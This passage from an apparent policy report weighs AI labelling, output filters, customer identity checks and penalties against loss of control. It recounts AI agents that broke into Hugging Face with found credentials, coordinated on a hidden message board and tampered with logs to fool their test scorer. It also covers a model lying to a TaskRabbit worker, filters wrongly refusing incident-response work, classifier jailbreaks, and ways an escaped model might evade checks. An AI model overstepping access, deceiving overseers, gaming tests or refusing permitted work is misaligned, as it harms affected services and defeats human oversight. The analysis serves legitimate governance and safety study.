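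California therefore depends on platforms to show people the information in hidden marks, and that duty does not start until January. A companion law, AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026), requires platforms to show whether origin data identify a post as AI-made and which system made it. Platforms may ignore data that do not follow a widely adopted standard. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, each day counts as a separate violation, and only public authorities can sue, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). California's marking duties do not cover text.

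China's rules cover text and require platforms to tell viewers how certain it is that content is AI-made. A platform must say that content is AI-made if it finds the hidden metadata, that it may be AI-made if only the uploader says so, and that it is suspected of being AI-made if the platform's own software finds traces. The rules also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge marks.

More than half of US states have narrower rules for elections that either ban deceptive AI-made campaign material or require disclaimers on it, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Federal courts have blocked California's and Hawaii's election deepfake laws because the laws might deter lawful satire and parody. *The AI Election Panic* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) argues that labels restrict speech less than bans do but can also raise First Amendment problems.

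### Whether platforms label, and whether labels change minds

Before the EU and California duties applied, platforms labelled AI content badly. In 2025 Indicator, the publication that Mantzarlis co-founded, put about 500 AI-made posts on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. In a smaller test that October, the Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its C2PA metadata intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a notice in the description. The tests show that adding metadata achieves almost nothing if the next company in the chain ignores it. But they measured what companies did voluntarily, so they are weak evidence of how platforms will behave under threat of a daily penalty.

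A label's effect depends on what people are looking at. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested several labels on social media posts with more than 7,500 Americans. Every label lowered belief in the posts' claims, but labels that said only that AI had made the content had little effect on people's willingness to engage with it. Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that people trusted headlines less when a label said AI had written them, whether or not the headlines were accurate.

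Labels seem least effective against AI-written arguments. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference, even though most readers believed the label. A photograph persuades because it seems to record an event, and learning that AI made it removes that reason to believe it, but an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

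Fake videos can still have some influence on viewers who have been warned about them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) showed people deepfakes of somebody confessing to a crime. Many who had read and believed a specific warning that the video was fake still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. All of these studies are survey experiments, and repeated exposure on a real platform could make labels either more familiar or easier to ignore.

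Labels are also weak against deliberate deception, because people who intend to deceive have the most reason to avoid them. Calvet-Bademunt calls their effectiveness questionable for this reason. He also reports that AI-made content had little measurable influence on the 2024 elections, and that ordinary editing software, which these laws mostly leave alone, worked about as well for spreading falsehoods. That evidence is now two years old and covers elections, not fraud. Labels probably do more to prevent innocent confusion than to stop deliberate fraud.

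### When the danger is an action

Unlike the deepfake crimes, the duty to mark content applies whether or not anyone means harm, so a company must mark a harmless holiday scene as well as a forged confession. But the duty still covers only content, and a mark lowers risk only if somebody sees the content and judges it differently because of the mark. A misaligned system can do damage without showing anyone any content, by running code, using accounts or copying data.

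The Commission's guidelines exempt most of the outputs that would matter for loss of control: source code, an agent's web requests and browser actions, the intermediate steps of its reasoning, and messages between agents that no person reads. The AI Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, mainly through code and web requests. Even without the testing exclusion, it is hard to find anything in the attack that Article 50 would have required OpenAI to mark. The exemptions make sense in a law against deception, because a watermark in a web request would not inform anyone.

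Under the guidelines, marking could still be part of a provider's wider measures against systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. This might help with loss of control in two ways.

A misaligned system may need to persuade a person to help it, for example by opening an account or approving a request. OpenAI's 2023 safety report on GPT-4 describes a small case from an outside group's test, in which the model asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had set up the task, so the case is stronger evidence that the model could deceive someone than that it was inclined to.

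Under the Commission's reading of Article 50, an agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts, and must also do so when asked. This would reduce the danger of losing control only if the notice came from software outside the model, such as a fixed header on every email, because a system that deceives people about its aims may well deceive them about being an AI. Recipients would also have to treat the agent's requests differently, and the result of Gallegos and colleagues gives little reason to expect that. A company could require a second person to approve any access an AI asks for, but that is a limit on permissions and works with or without a label. Disclosure adds nothing for the developer's own staff, who already know they are dealing with an AI.

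The guidelines may help a little more with supervision. Agents should identify themselves to the people instructing them at key steps, such as authorisation and validation, including when they rely on another AI system's output. A supervisor could then notice that no human had checked a result.

Marks can also identify AI agents to online services. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face did not know at first whose they were. If the agents' requests had carried a signature naming the company that ran them, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI at once. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that uses websites on a person's behalf, already signs its requests so that a site can verify where they came from. The Commission suggests that digital identity wallets could hold proof of an agent's identity and permissions, but it offers this as a way to inform people, and Article 50's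 duty to disclose does not cover exchanges between machines.

To help with loss of control, a law would have to require signatures during internal use as well as after release. The company's network equipment would have to add the signatures at a point the agent could not alter, because an agent that signs its own requests could stop doing so. Online services would also have to block or restrict unsigned automated requests. Such a rule would help investigators even when it failed to prevent an attack. It would still miss an agent that passed for a human customer, because a service may have no reason to require a signature when the login is valid.

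## Filters on what AI models produce for users

Output filters are software that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks forbidden material. They can stop content from reaching people, whereas a label shows where the content came from. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that sell access to powerful models use filters to refuse help with weapons and cyberattacks.

### The path of a request

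Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a chemical weapon may face four defences. The first is the model's training, in which developers reward it for declining dangerous requests, but users keep finding unusual prompts, called jailbreaks, that make it answer anyway.

The second is a classifier on the request. This separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it protects, scores how likely the request is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the user gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, sends blocked requests to one of the company's less capable Opus models.

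The third is a classifier that scores the model's output as it is written and can cut the answer off partway. This helps when an innocent-looking request leads to a dangerous answer.

Account review comes last, after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days partly to catch abuse spread over several requests, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A company that finds such abuse can close the account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that no single layer is a perfect defence but argues that the layers together make the model very difficult to misuse.

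### Training a classifier from a written list

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented method. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic, began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics included acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed topics included high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without examples of what to allow, a classifier tends to flag anything on the subject.

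A model that had never been trained to refuse then wrote sample requests and answers for every category on the list. Software created more samples by translating and rephrasing these, and by disguising them in ways attackers are known to use. The researchers added harmless conversations and trained the classifier on all the examples, each labeled harmful or harmless.

Engineers change what the classifier blocks by rewriting its rules and retraining it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Over the following weeks, the company rewrote the rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests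 diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in testing. People could now ask about their lab results, but virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use the model for much of their work.

### Missed harm and wrongful refusal

A classifier blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more dangerous requests but also refuses more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately sets its thresholds low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra band a "safety margin". When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They still disrupted independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions dropped from about 93% to 56%.

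Even a small false-alarm rate matters because nearly all requests are harmless. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the firm Astroware AI, describes a free classifier modelled on Anthropic's that missed 9.5% of harmful prompts in benchmark tests and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The table applies those rates to a hypothetical service that receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful. It also shows the results for a filter that misses the same share of harmful requests but wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless ones.

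| Daily result | 4.3% false alarms | 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | about 90 | about 90 |
| Harmful requests missed | about 10 | about 10 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 43,000 | about 500 |
| Share of refusals that were justified | 0.2% | 15% |

With the first filter, staff who wanted to find the 90 dangerous users would have to look through about 43,000 other people's requests every day. Reducing false alarms would greatly lower that number, while catching the last ten harmful requests would barely affect it. The comparison is a little unfair to HaloGuard, whose false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary use because benchmarks contain many more borderline cases than everyday traffic does.

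### How well the strongest filters work

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one approach that works on nearly every question in a field. Universal jailbreaks are the main worry because a novice who wants to build a weapon needs reliable help with many steps. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No one reported a jailbreak that obtained all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

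But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. One apparent success in the test came from a software error outside the classifier, which kept sending users text for a short while after the classifier had flagged it.

The second system was meant to be practical and covered only chemical weapons. It blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts that the researchers generated automatically, compared with 14% for a model that relied on its training alone. Because those attempts did not come from people adapting to the filter, the 95% figure is weaker evidence about determined attackers than the prototype's result. The system raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

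The latest full account of a successor is *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic. Its classifier reads each answer together with the request that produced it, because some answers look harmless in isolation. To save money, the system first runs a very cheap check called a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. About 5.5% of traffic looked suspicious enough to go on to a larger classifier, whose score the system then combined with the probe's.

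In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. It used 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on eight forbidden questions. They found no universal jailbreak and one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight. In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts, an early version of the probe, working alone, let through roughly 1.4%.

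The reductions in cost and refusals are large and fairly convincing, but the gain in security is less certain. The previous generation had shown 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would uncover between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. Cunningham and colleagues also disclose that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic now thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Filters of this quality make misuse slow and expensive, especially for beginners, but only on models that a company hosts itself, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filters.

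### What the law requires and what companies choose

Anthropic built its first constitutional classifiers under its own safety policy. China has come closer to requiring such filters. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) is a national standard for generative AI services, in effect since 1 November 2025. Regulators refer to it when they enforce China's AI rules, though it is not a law.

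Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, summarises the pass marks. A service must keep a library of forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that it ought to refuse. When testers draw 300 of those questions, the service must refuse at least 95%. It must also keep at least 500 legitimate questions and may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. The second limit is sensible, because a service could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything. But both tests use prepared questions, so they are a poor measure of how well a filter withstands new attacks. The introduction to *Cybersecurity Technology*, an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also notes that fierce competition among Chinese developers makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are.

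Filters are one of the safeguards that a provider can use to comply with the EU's ban on nudifying tools, but the ban does not require them.

Governments can also push a company to tighten its filters without a law that requires filtering. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, because it had learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

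Anthropic says the bypass was minor and that weaker models, including competitors' products, found the same flaws when the company tested them. The new classifier also wrongly flags more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down a weakness in its own product, but the episode still suggests how regulation by emergency order can go wrong. An official who orders a company to close one reported bypass can easily check that it has done so, but programmers whose harmless requests are flagged now get answers from a weaker model.

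### When a filter turns away the defenders

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, filters on AI models hindered the defenders rather than the attackers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with leading models, through their makers' commercial services. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the log, which contained stolen credentials, stayed inside the company.

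Hugging Face does not name the providers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, they refused work that Anthropic means to allow. In its published list of cybersecurity uses, Anthropic counts log analysis and incident response as benign and says any blocks on them are probably false alarms.

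Citing the incident, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His argument is strong for reading attack logs, since the filter delayed only the victim and an unfiltered model did the job well. It is much weaker for biological weapons, where Anthropic believes Fable 5 could give a malicious user help they could not find anywhere else. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models, and advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. AI companies also offer some verified defenders less restricted access.

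This matters for loss of control because the intruder was a misaligned system, and a safeguard against misuse slowed down the people investigating what it had done.

### Where a product filter stops

A rule requiring output filters would make the company running a model act when a request or an answer contained forbidden material. It could lower risk even where nobody meant harm, because a classifier scores text, not motives. For example, if a model gave a gardener unrequested instructions for making a poison, the filter could block them. Such a rule therefore reaches somewhat further than a criminal law on deepfakes. It is still a misuse-specific remedy, since it depends on a list of harmful topics and covers what passes between a product and its outside users.

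These filters often don't cover a company's internal use of its models. OpenAI ran the July test without the classifiers that block dangerous hacking in its products. Turning them on would not have been a simple fix, because the test, ExploitGym, requires models to write working attack code, and a filter that blocked such code would have left nothing to measure. OpenAI needed a check that allowed attacks on the practice target and stopped attacks on everyone else. The commands can look the same in both cases, and the difference is who gave permission. Anthropic has the same problem with human customers. It blocks much of the everyday work of professional security testers because it cannot yet tell who is authorised to do it.

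Other safeguards from OpenAI's products might have done more. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software. OpenAI also found that its system for reviewing agents' actions would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. These are the company's own findings, made after it knew what to look for. They are still evidence that product safeguards are relevant to loss of control, since part of the trouble was that OpenAI had not extended them to its internal tests.

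A list of dangerous topics would have been little use at the start. OpenAI traces the affair to 12 May, when an agent in training left a note in a shared software store to ask other agents for a missing file. The note had nothing to do with weapons or malicious code, but it was the first entry on what became an unauthorised message board, where agents later exchanged login credentials and divided up the work of the intrusion.

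### Watching the model instead of the user

Defenders of filters can reply that the same technology works on a model's own conduct. Sharma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that engineers could adapt their method to misalignment by changing the constitution. It might list forbidden actions instead of forbidden topics, such as using a password that the task did not supply or contacting a machine outside the test.

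Recent research gives this reply some support. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes small additions to a model, trained on texts written from a constitution, that made it behave better in tests of both misuse and misalignment. The training texts contained no jailbreaks or harmful requests. These additions change the model's behaviour rather than monitor it, so they strengthen the first of the four defences more than they strengthen the filters.

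Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested the kind of probe that Cunningham and colleagues used. They applied it to harmful requests and also to truthfulness and sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They measured how often a probe ranked a pair of examples in the wrong order, where guessing gives 50%. For true and false statements, the error fell from 18% in the smallest model of one family to 5.6% in the largest, which had 144 times as many parameters. Probes may therefore work better as models grow.

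The sycophancy test is less impressive than it sounds. The assistant agreed with the user in every scripted conversation, and the probe had to identify the conversations where the user's claim was false. A probe could succeed by recognising false claims, without detecting why the assistant agreed. Ranking two examples correctly is also much easier than checking millions of ordinary actions with few false alarms.

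OpenAI has monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, but it was not using them on the July tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitors with hindsight. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that such monitoring offers little practical protection, because detecting misconduct in one record is very different from raising useful alarms across millions. Monitoring at that scale would indeed produce many false alarms, but a developer can tolerate more of them in its own tests than in a product. Pausing a suspicious test takes some researchers' time but does not turn away a customer.

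Monitoring also helps only if people act on the alerts. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, Axios reported. An internal team had noticed the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in evaluations or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

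For filters to guard against loss of control, a law would have to cover internal use, including training and testing, and require monitors that look for unauthorised actions, whatever the topic. It would also have to require that someone with the power to stop a run respond to the alarms. Today's monitors miss some misconduct, raise false alarms and may fail against a model that conceals what it is doing.

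## Identity checks on customers of AI and cloud companies

Filters often fail to distinguish security researchers from criminals, because both may ask for the same code. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to address this by requiring sellers to find out who a customer is before providing a service. Governments and companies have proposed or adopted such checks for people who rent large amounts of computing power, want access to the most capable AI models, or order synthetic DNA.

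### How banks check their customers

American banks have checked customers for decades, mainly to stop money laundering and terrorist financing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes the steps. A bank identifies the customer and, if the customer is a company, the people who ultimately own or control it. It verifies this information and assesses how risky the customer is, examining riskier customers more closely. The bank then monitors the account and reports suspicious activity to a bureau of the US Treasury.

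The system took a long time to work and still has gaps. Regulators did not enforce the reporting duty from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers broke large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that Congress has made a crime. People also still hide behind shell companies, which exist mostly on paper. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on preventing financial crime.

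### Renting computing power

Most AI developers rent the chips they use to train models from cloud companies. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government make those companies check any customer who rents enough computing power to train a frontier model. They suggested an initial threshold of the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time.

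Cloud companies could apply the threshold without looking at customers' data, because they already bill by the hour for each chip. If the threshold were 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a customer who rented 10,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, would have to pass the check. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total would be 10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 million, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

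Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the cloud company would then collect the names of the customer's directors and of anyone who owned at least a quarter of the business or substantially controlled it. It would compare the names with government lists, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs might include money from an unclear source or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

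Structuring would be a problem here too. If the customer in the example divided the order equally among three cloud companies, each would see only about 10²⁵ operations, half the threshold. Egan and Heim wanted the companies to share information to catch this, but noted that antitrust law might restrict what competitors can share. They also conceded that the scheme would miss smaller models that can already help with chemical weapons or hacking. The scheme was better suited to showing governments who was building the most powerful models than to catching every criminal.

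In January 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep accounts. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security traces the idea to an order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to deal with foreign hackers who rent American computers.

A later order by President Biden created a duty to report AI training. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a cloud company would have to report any deal with a foreign customer if it knew the deal could result in a large AI model with potential uses in malicious hacking. The duty would also apply if the company deliberately avoided finding out.

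Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and there seems to be no final rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), though the entry relies on a copy from March 2025. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the continued lack of checks even though both administrations proposed them. It gives the example of Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. This became known only because Reuters journalists searched through Chinese procurement documents.

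Congress has concentrated on that gap. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department does not treat renting out the same chips over the internet as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department control such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). At the end of July the Senate, where an earlier version had stalled, had not yet voted on it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) suggested that it might pass as part of the annual defence bill.

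Even if the Act passes, its effect will depend on later regulations. Freshfields explains that the Act leaves the Commerce Department to choose which chips, countries and customers to restrict. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's text defines cloud services too narrowly. The Act would not itself require identity checks, but a cloud company could hardly refuse forbidden customers without identifying its customers.

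### Access to the strongest models

AI companies use identity checks mainly to relax their own filters for approved customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets defenders apply to use its models for security work that the ordinary filters might block. OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme after the July attack. Anthropic lets anyone buy Fable, but organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply for Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

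Identity checks are a sensible answer to filters' false alarms. A company can let a known hospital laboratory ask about viruses without letting everyone do so, and can still refuse the laboratory's requests for malicious code. But approval takes time, so a victim who applies during an attack may get access too late.

Verifying identities would also let companies comply with orders that cover only some customers without cutting off the rest. If Anthropic had already known its customers' nationalities in June 2026, it could have kept serving Americans when the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

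However, checking that a customer is honest does not make the model safer. An approved security firm that means no harm may run an agent with weaker filters, and the agent may still attack the wrong target. OpenAI itself was running the models that broke into Hugging Face, with reduced safeguards, so customer checks would not have prevented the break-in.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists routinely order DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. Suppliers can screen these orders by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening matters for AI because a model's advice on building a virus is of little use to someone who cannot get the DNA.

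American rules have relied on conditions attached to research funding. In April 2024 the White House science office issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from gene synthesis suppliers that screened both orders and customers. It put no direct duty on suppliers, so one that sold only to privately funded customers could ignore it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. An early bill to regulate suppliers directly, the Securing Gene Synthesis Act of 2023, expired when that Congress ended.

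A misaligned AI agent that took over a real laboratory's account might pass the customer check, but its order would still go through sequence screening, whose result doesn't depend on who places the order or why. The agent would also need a person or an automated laboratory to receive the parcel and do the experiments.

### Who counts as a customer

A know-your-customer rule requires a seller to check who a customer is when the customer opens an account or places an order. The rule can lower risk even when nobody means harm, because a seller may refuse a customer it cannot identify, whatever that customer intends. It is still a remedy designed for misuse, because it works only when there is a customer to check.

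During training and internal testing, there is usually no new customer to identify. A developer that runs a model on its own chips has no customer to check. If it rents the chips, the cloud company will verify that the customer is, say, OpenAI and let the work go ahead. That check could not have uncovered the unauthorised message board on which OpenAI's agents planned their attack, because it would have covered only the company's identity, not what its agents were doing.

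Egan and Heim noticed part of this problem. They suggested that large technology companies using their own chips might also have to monitor use and keep records, but left the question for further research. They also saw that an identity check could enforce other rules. If a government made safety practices compulsory, a cloud company could refuse to rent out frontier amounts of computing power until the customer confirmed that it followed them. This would help against loss of control, but the benefit would come from the safety rule that the identity check enforced.

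### When the customer is an escaped system

Identity checks look more valuable once a model has escaped. A misaligned system that copied its own weights out of its developer's network would need chips to run on, and probably accounts, money and somewhere to store data. It would have no passport or company registration to show a cloud company that checked its customers' identities. Egan and Heim make this argument in a footnote. They imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm, seeking computing power for more copies of itself, and they want cloud companies to make sure that anyone who gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

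Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire on their own, enough resources and permissions to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. A working identity check would make some of those resources harder for an AI system to acquire.

Some experimental evidence suggests that identity checks can hinder a model trying to replicate itself. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the separate skills that a model would need to do this. The models could rent machines from cloud companies but struggled to pass identity checks. Those models date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's, so the result doesn't show whether identity checks are still an obstacle.

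The actual proposals would miss much of what an escaped system needs. Egan and Heim set their threshold for training a model, and running one takes far less computation. An escaped model that fits on 16 of the chips in the earlier example would use about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year of continuous running, or 1% of the threshold, so no check would occur. Lowering the threshold would undercut much of the scheme's appeal, which was that it would affect very few customers. A check on everyone who rents 16 chips would burden many ordinary businesses and universities.

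The Commerce Department's rule has no such threshold for its identity checks, but it covers only foreign customers. The Remote Access Security Act likewise concerns access by a "foreign person". A model that escaped from an American company and rented computers under an American name would fall outside both, unless the cloud company found out that the name was false.

A capable system might also pay a person to open the account, act through a shell company, or avoid the check by buying second-hand chips and hiring someone to set them up. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access, and a deceived user may pass the check with a genuine passport. Longterm Wiki's summary of an analysis by METR, a research group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reports that METR found no decisive barrier to rogue agents obtaining computing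 power, but that its researchers disagreed about whether those agents would reach a dangerous scale.

Checks could still help after someone discovered the escape. *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a doubt about whether Amazon's administrators would have the legal right to switch off a rogue AI running on Amazon's servers, even if they wanted to. An identity rule would give them a simple ground for closing the account, because the customer had lied about its identity. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on regulating AI through cloud companies, goes further and argues that these companies should have legal duties to keep records, verify what customers do and act against those who break the rules.

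Identity checks are of some use against an escaped system, particularly a clumsy one, because they slow it down and may leave records for investigators, but they do nothing to prevent the escape. Egan and Heim argue that the checks would help against escaped systems but, judging by the space they give this argument, do not rate it very highly. Their case for the checks is mainly about foreign militaries, misuse and government oversight.

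### Accounts that belonged to someone else

The July incident is a hard test for this argument because the agents did not need to open an account in their own name. They ran on machines that OpenAI already controlled. Outside its network, they used publicly exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services. According to OpenAI, they relayed traffic and staged material through one account and stored data in another. They read what was in the other two but did not use them to further the attack. They also used public tools, such as sites for sharing code snippets, without breaking into any accounts there.

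An identity check when those four accounts were opened would probably have made no difference, because the agents arrived later with valid login details. Hugging Face also already knew OpenAI as a customer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) recounts that on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data had been affected. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's own agents were responsible.

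An alert about "unusual identity-related API call activity", meaning odd automated requests to do with identities, led OpenAI to the agents. This is more like the later steps of the banking system, in which a bank monitors an account and reports what it cannot explain, than the identity check at the start.

### Reporting activity that nobody can explain

A rule built on those later steps would make cloud companies and other online services report automated activity that an account's owner could not explain. Because the activity itself would trigger the report, the rule would cover both a criminal with a stolen password and an AI agent that had found one. The closest bill is much narrower. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June (IANS, 2026, *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act*). It would let cloud companies tell the Commerce Department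 about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, but would not require them to. The history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that few companies would report voluntarily.

Somebody would also have to compare the reports. In July the evidence was spread across Hugging Face, OpenAI and the four services whose accounts the agents had entered. OpenAI has been notifying service owners itself, which suggests that some of them had not noticed. A shared reporting office might have connected the cases before 20 July, but it would have had to work very fast to prevent the damage. Forlini reports that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, before Hugging Face had said anything publicly.

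A duty to report every odd login would give investigators more reports than they could handle, because much ordinary internet traffic is automated. The rule would need narrower triggers, such as exposed login details suddenly being used from a new place, or many programs copying the same unusual action. The July agents' behavior would have set off the second trigger. After one agent worked out that uploading a malicious dataset could make Hugging Face's server share unrelated files, hundreds of others were using the method within hours.

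The developer would need a matching duty that covered internal use. It could keep a list of the accounts and login details that its agents may use, and report any attempt to use others as an incident, even if the attempt failed. The records would have to be out of the agents' reach. METR and Redwood Research, which examined the July transcripts at OpenAI's request, told Forlini that the agents had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions to fool the program that scored their test.

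## Penalties for harmful uses of AI

Identity checks and activity reports can help investigators find an offender, whom the courts can punish. Legislators hope the prospect of punishment will also deter others. Several bills in Congress would raise the penalties for fraud committed with AI. Many opponents of wider AI regulation argue that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone.

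### How punishment is supposed to deter

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A would-be offender compares the gain from a crime with the expected punishment, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity.

Suppose a swindler can make $50,000 by phoning pensioners in a cloned voice. The courts punish 2% of such swindlers, and he would consider the punishment, including prison, as bad as losing $1 million. His expected penalty is 0.02 × $1 million, or $20,000, which is less than he would make. If Congress doubled the punishment, the expected penalty would rise to $40,000, still less than his gain. Tripling either the punishment or the chance of it would raise the expected penalty to $60,000, enough to deter a rational swindler.

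Offenders respond more to the chance of getting caught than to the length of the sentence, as the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review of research on deterrence. Tripling the sentence therefore deters less than tripling the chance of getting caught, although the two are equivalent in theory. Many people who run phone and internet scams live abroad, where American police have trouble reaching them, so longer sentences may change little.

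A penalty also deters only if someone weighs it against the gain. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no person did so, because no person had chosen to attack. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and they could not be fined or imprisoned. A penalty could have influenced the people who decided how to run the test, but only if it applied to that decision and not just to the break-in.

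### Heavier penalties for fraud with AI

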